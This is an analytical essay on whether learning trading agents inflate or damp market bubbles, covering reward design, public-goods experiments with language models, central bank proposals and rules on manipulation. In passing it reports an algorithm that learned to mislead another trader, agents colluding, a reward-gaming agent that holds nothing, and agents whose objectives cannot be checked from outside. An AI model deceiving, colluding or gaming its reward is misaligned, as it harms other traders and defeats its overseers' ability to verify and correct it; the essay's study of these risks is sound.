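In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) asked whether a trading algorithm that has experienced bubbles will help to prevent them. Their simulated stock market contained 50 traders who knew roughly what the stock was worth, 500 noise traders, a market maker, and a small number of trend followers. Five especially aggressive trend followers created the bubbles by buying or selling at whatever price they could get. The researchers removed those five to create a calm market for comparison.

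The researchers trained five versions of a learning trader. The first was trained only on calm markets, while bubbles made up 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the training for the others. Each version acted once a minute and received a reward equal to the change in the value of its cash and shares. The researchers then ran each version 1,000 times in markets set up to produce a bubble.

| | Trained without bubbles | Trained only on bubbles |
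|---|---|---|
| Average profit, as a share of starting cash | 45% | 99% |
| Average gap between price and value in a bubble | 7,936 | 6,366 |
| Average length of a bubble | 68 minutes | 50 minutes |

The trader without experience bought when buy orders outnumbered sell orders and when the price had risen over the past hour. In one market the researchers examined closely, it doubled the size of the bubble and lost heavily when the price fell. The trader with full experience sold after longer rises, of two or three hours, and in the same market it kept the price within 1 per cent of value. It sold into the bubble because doing so made more money, not because it had been instructed to stabilise the price.

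The experienced algorithm that Zhu and colleagues describe as acting like a value trader never saw the stock's value. It had learned that a long rise usually reverses, which was true in that market because the stock's value always drifted back to its average. If good news had permanently raised the value, the same habit would have made it sell too cheaply and delay the correction.

The simulation also ensured that the buying behind each bubble stopped the same day, because it barred the five aggressive traders from placing orders after 12,000 seconds (three hours and 20 minutes). An algorithm trained on the years from 1996 to 1999 would instead have learned that betting against technology shares lost money. Algorithms that learn from experience learn whatever was profitable in their training market, and Dou's planning algorithms learned to inflate prices.

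Zhu and colleagues suggest that memory could produce a cycle in which a crash makes traders cautious until they forget it. This resembles the difference Greenwood and Nagel found between younger and older fund managers. A developer can keep old crashes in an algorithm's training for as long as it runs, which is harder to do with people. Developers would still have to decide how many bubbles to include, and an algorithm trained only on bubbles might trade poorly in calm markets, which the tests did not cover.

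### What earns a reward

Another approach is to change the reward. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues gave their cryptocurrency traders the same basic reward: profit after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding the asset during a crash. They created three kinds of trader by adding to this reward. The "rational arbitrageur" received extra penalties for volatility and for frequent trading. The "manipulator" received a bonus for frequent trading and gave little weight to future rewards. The "herd-follower" received a bonus for holding more of the asset after the price had risen and less after it had fallen.

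Periods of heavy loss were most frequent but shortest for the herd-followers, and least frequent but longest for the manipulators. These early results come from about 1,750 hours of trading per currency. The paper describes them as based on one training run for each set-up, but mentions five elsewhere.

For two of the three currencies, a version of the rational arbitrageur learned to own nothing, which avoids every penalty but leaves it unable to correct prices. A developer who punishes risk too heavily will get an agent that looks perfectly safe but contributes nothing.

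The herd-followers' short losses are misleading in a different way. The agents could be fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and a herd-follower moved one step closer to being out after each fall. Aldridge proves that a herd-follower that reacts to the latest price change therefore can't lose money for more than two periods in a row. Selling protects the agent from further loss, but in a market where trades move prices, it also prolongs the fall for everyone else. A firm that tests an agent only on the agent's own losses will therefore approve one that is good at selling before others do.

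A better reward would include the effect on other traders, but that is hard to measure. A penalty for making prices less accurate requires somebody to know the right price. Penalizing agents for buying after a rise would avoid this problem, but it would also punish traders who help a price catch up with slow-moving news. If only one firm changes its agents' reward or prompts them not to speculate, it may lose money to firms that don't.

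### When everyone benefits and one agent pays

An accurate price helps people who never paid for the research behind it, and a town benefits when an engineer spends her evening explaining that its water is safe. The price and the explanation are both public goods, which people can enjoy without contributing. Economists expect people to produce too little of a public good, because each person would rather let somebody else contribute.

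Two studies suggest that reasoning can make language models less willing to contribute to a group. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models choose whether to keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among the group. Each player earns more by keeping the points, but the group earns most if everybody gives. GPT-4o gave in 96 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20 per cent. GPT-4o also gave less when it was made to reason through several steps first. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

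In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group without that option. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high. The o1 series had much more difficulty doing so, and several models stuck to fixed strategies regardless of the results.

The reasoning models acted rationally, since a player who wants only points should keep them. This weakens the hope that more capable agents will correct errors out of good sense. But the models are now old, and a tendency to give points away in an abstract game may be a poor predictor of whether a model will correct a false rumour. Developers can also train for the behaviour they want, as GPT-5.2 showed by arguing against a conspiracy theory that its instructions told it to promote.

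A more dependable remedy is to pay the agent that corrects, as with the market makers in Aldridge's model of a cryptocurrency exchange. A market maker that takes the other side of the herd's trades earns

φ − λhq

per unit, where φ is the fee it receives and λhq is what it loses on average when the trend continues. A uniform charge on trading can't make correction pay. A high enough charge drives away the riders, but it makes betting against the herd even less profitable.

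Whether the market makers stay depends heavily on their fee. With Aldridge's numbers and a fee of 0.20, they leave once the riders' capital exceeds 0.51. The formula implies that a fee of 0.21 would raise that threshold to 0.77, and a fee of 0.19 would lower it to 0.36. With a fee above about 0.217, no amount of riding would drive them out. Real markets won't have such neat thresholds, but the direction is plausible, and it means that competition between market makers can lower fees, making ordinary trading cheaper but a collapse more likely.

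To fund the payment, Aldridge favours a system that many exchanges already use, in which traders who accept an offer pay a charge and those who post offers receive a rebate. Riders pay the charge, but so does a value trader who wants to sell an overpriced share immediately. The rebate also doesn't help against a trend that is already under way, because market makers in the model dampen only the start of a trend.

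### What central banks propose

The Bank of England's position has changed quickly. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee that oversees Britain's financial stability, told Parliament that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Bank was testing whether AI agents might herd and so deepen a sell-off. The Bank was responding to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of waiting to see what happened.

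In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change fast. If agents react alike to the same triggers, they could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the ones their owners set. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that should show which features of an agent's design cause herding.

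Breeden suggested two kinds of remedy for the simulations to explore. One is to include public policy goals in the agents' objectives, which raises the difficulties of measurement and competition described above. The other is to limit or halt trading across the market if faulty models cause a collapse. She also said human approval of every action is "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a possible break with years of insistence that existing rules were enough.

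Hall's own warning came on 11 November 2026, in a speech called *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises Hall as saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning people's readiness to take the other side of a trade. Later that month, Hall's committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or deal with each other across firms (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

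In December 2025, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and other advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the European Union's financial system, made broader proposals in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. They suggested adjusting the capital and cash that financial firms must hold, improving circuit breakers, and updating the rules on market abuse. They also proposed "skin in the game", which would make those who supply or use AI bear some of the losses it causes. This would strengthen Friedman's mechanism, in which losses remove those who push prices the wrong way, but it wouldn't penalise successful riders or manipulators, because they don't lose money.

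These proposals rest mostly on theory and simulation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, found that none of the studies it reviewed recorded coordination between firms in a live market. That could mean such coordination is rare, or that nobody outside the firms has the records needed to detect it.

### Rules that don't depend on intent

Laws that require proof of intent work poorly for learning algorithms, because the owner can truthfully say she asked only for profit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which an algorithm that controlled posts on a social feed learned to mislead another trader and raised its profit by about 50 per cent.

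American law on price manipulation generally requires proof that someone meant to distort the price. European rules suit algorithms better because they prohibit trades that are likely to send misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level. The trader can defend such a trade by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice.

Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that humans may be unable to translate an AI agent's way of deciding into their own concepts, and therefore unable to verify its objectives from outside. An agent, however, can learn how people respond. If he is right, reading an agent's reasoning or questioning its owner won't establish what it was trying to do, which is a deeper reason for looking at its conduct. He recommends keeping some markets separate so that humans can fall back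 on them, and giving central banks simpler rules.

Authorities can apply some controls without establishing an agent's motive. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, lists several for agents that hold digital wallets. Authorities could require owners to register the wallets, cap the amounts that agents move, flag unusual transactions, and prepare to cut agents off in an emergency. The post describes these controls as reversible, so authorities could relax them if fears about the agents prove exaggerated.

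The weakness of a rule about effects is that it requires a way to tell harmful effects from useful ones. A trader who learns good news early buys, moves the price and sells later at a profit, just as a harmful speculator does. In De Long and colleagues' model of trend following, each speculator is too small to move the price but together they double it, so an inspector who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Caps avoid the need to tell harmful trades from useful ones by treating all large trades alike, but a cap that stops one fund from buying a million shares at 90 also stops another from selling a million.

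### The cost to liquidity

Restrictions on automated trading put its benefits at risk. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the gradual introduction of automated price quotes on the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading. It narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies, and made quoted prices more informative. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* that fast traders, on the whole, traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. These studies cover older and simpler programs than today's agents, but a rule that makes all automated trading expensive would also discourage trades that correct prices.

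A trading halt is less burdensome because it has no drawbacks on days when it isn't used. But traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day after 7 per cent. Prices hit both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the system that evening. Share prices were already under pressure, so the rule didn't cause the whole fall, but the short distance between the two limits left very little time for anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause.

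A switch that turns off only AI agents would avoid closing the market, but it would also remove any AI market makers that were buying while others sold. A regulator would therefore need to know which agents were buying before switching any of them off, and would have only minutes to find out.
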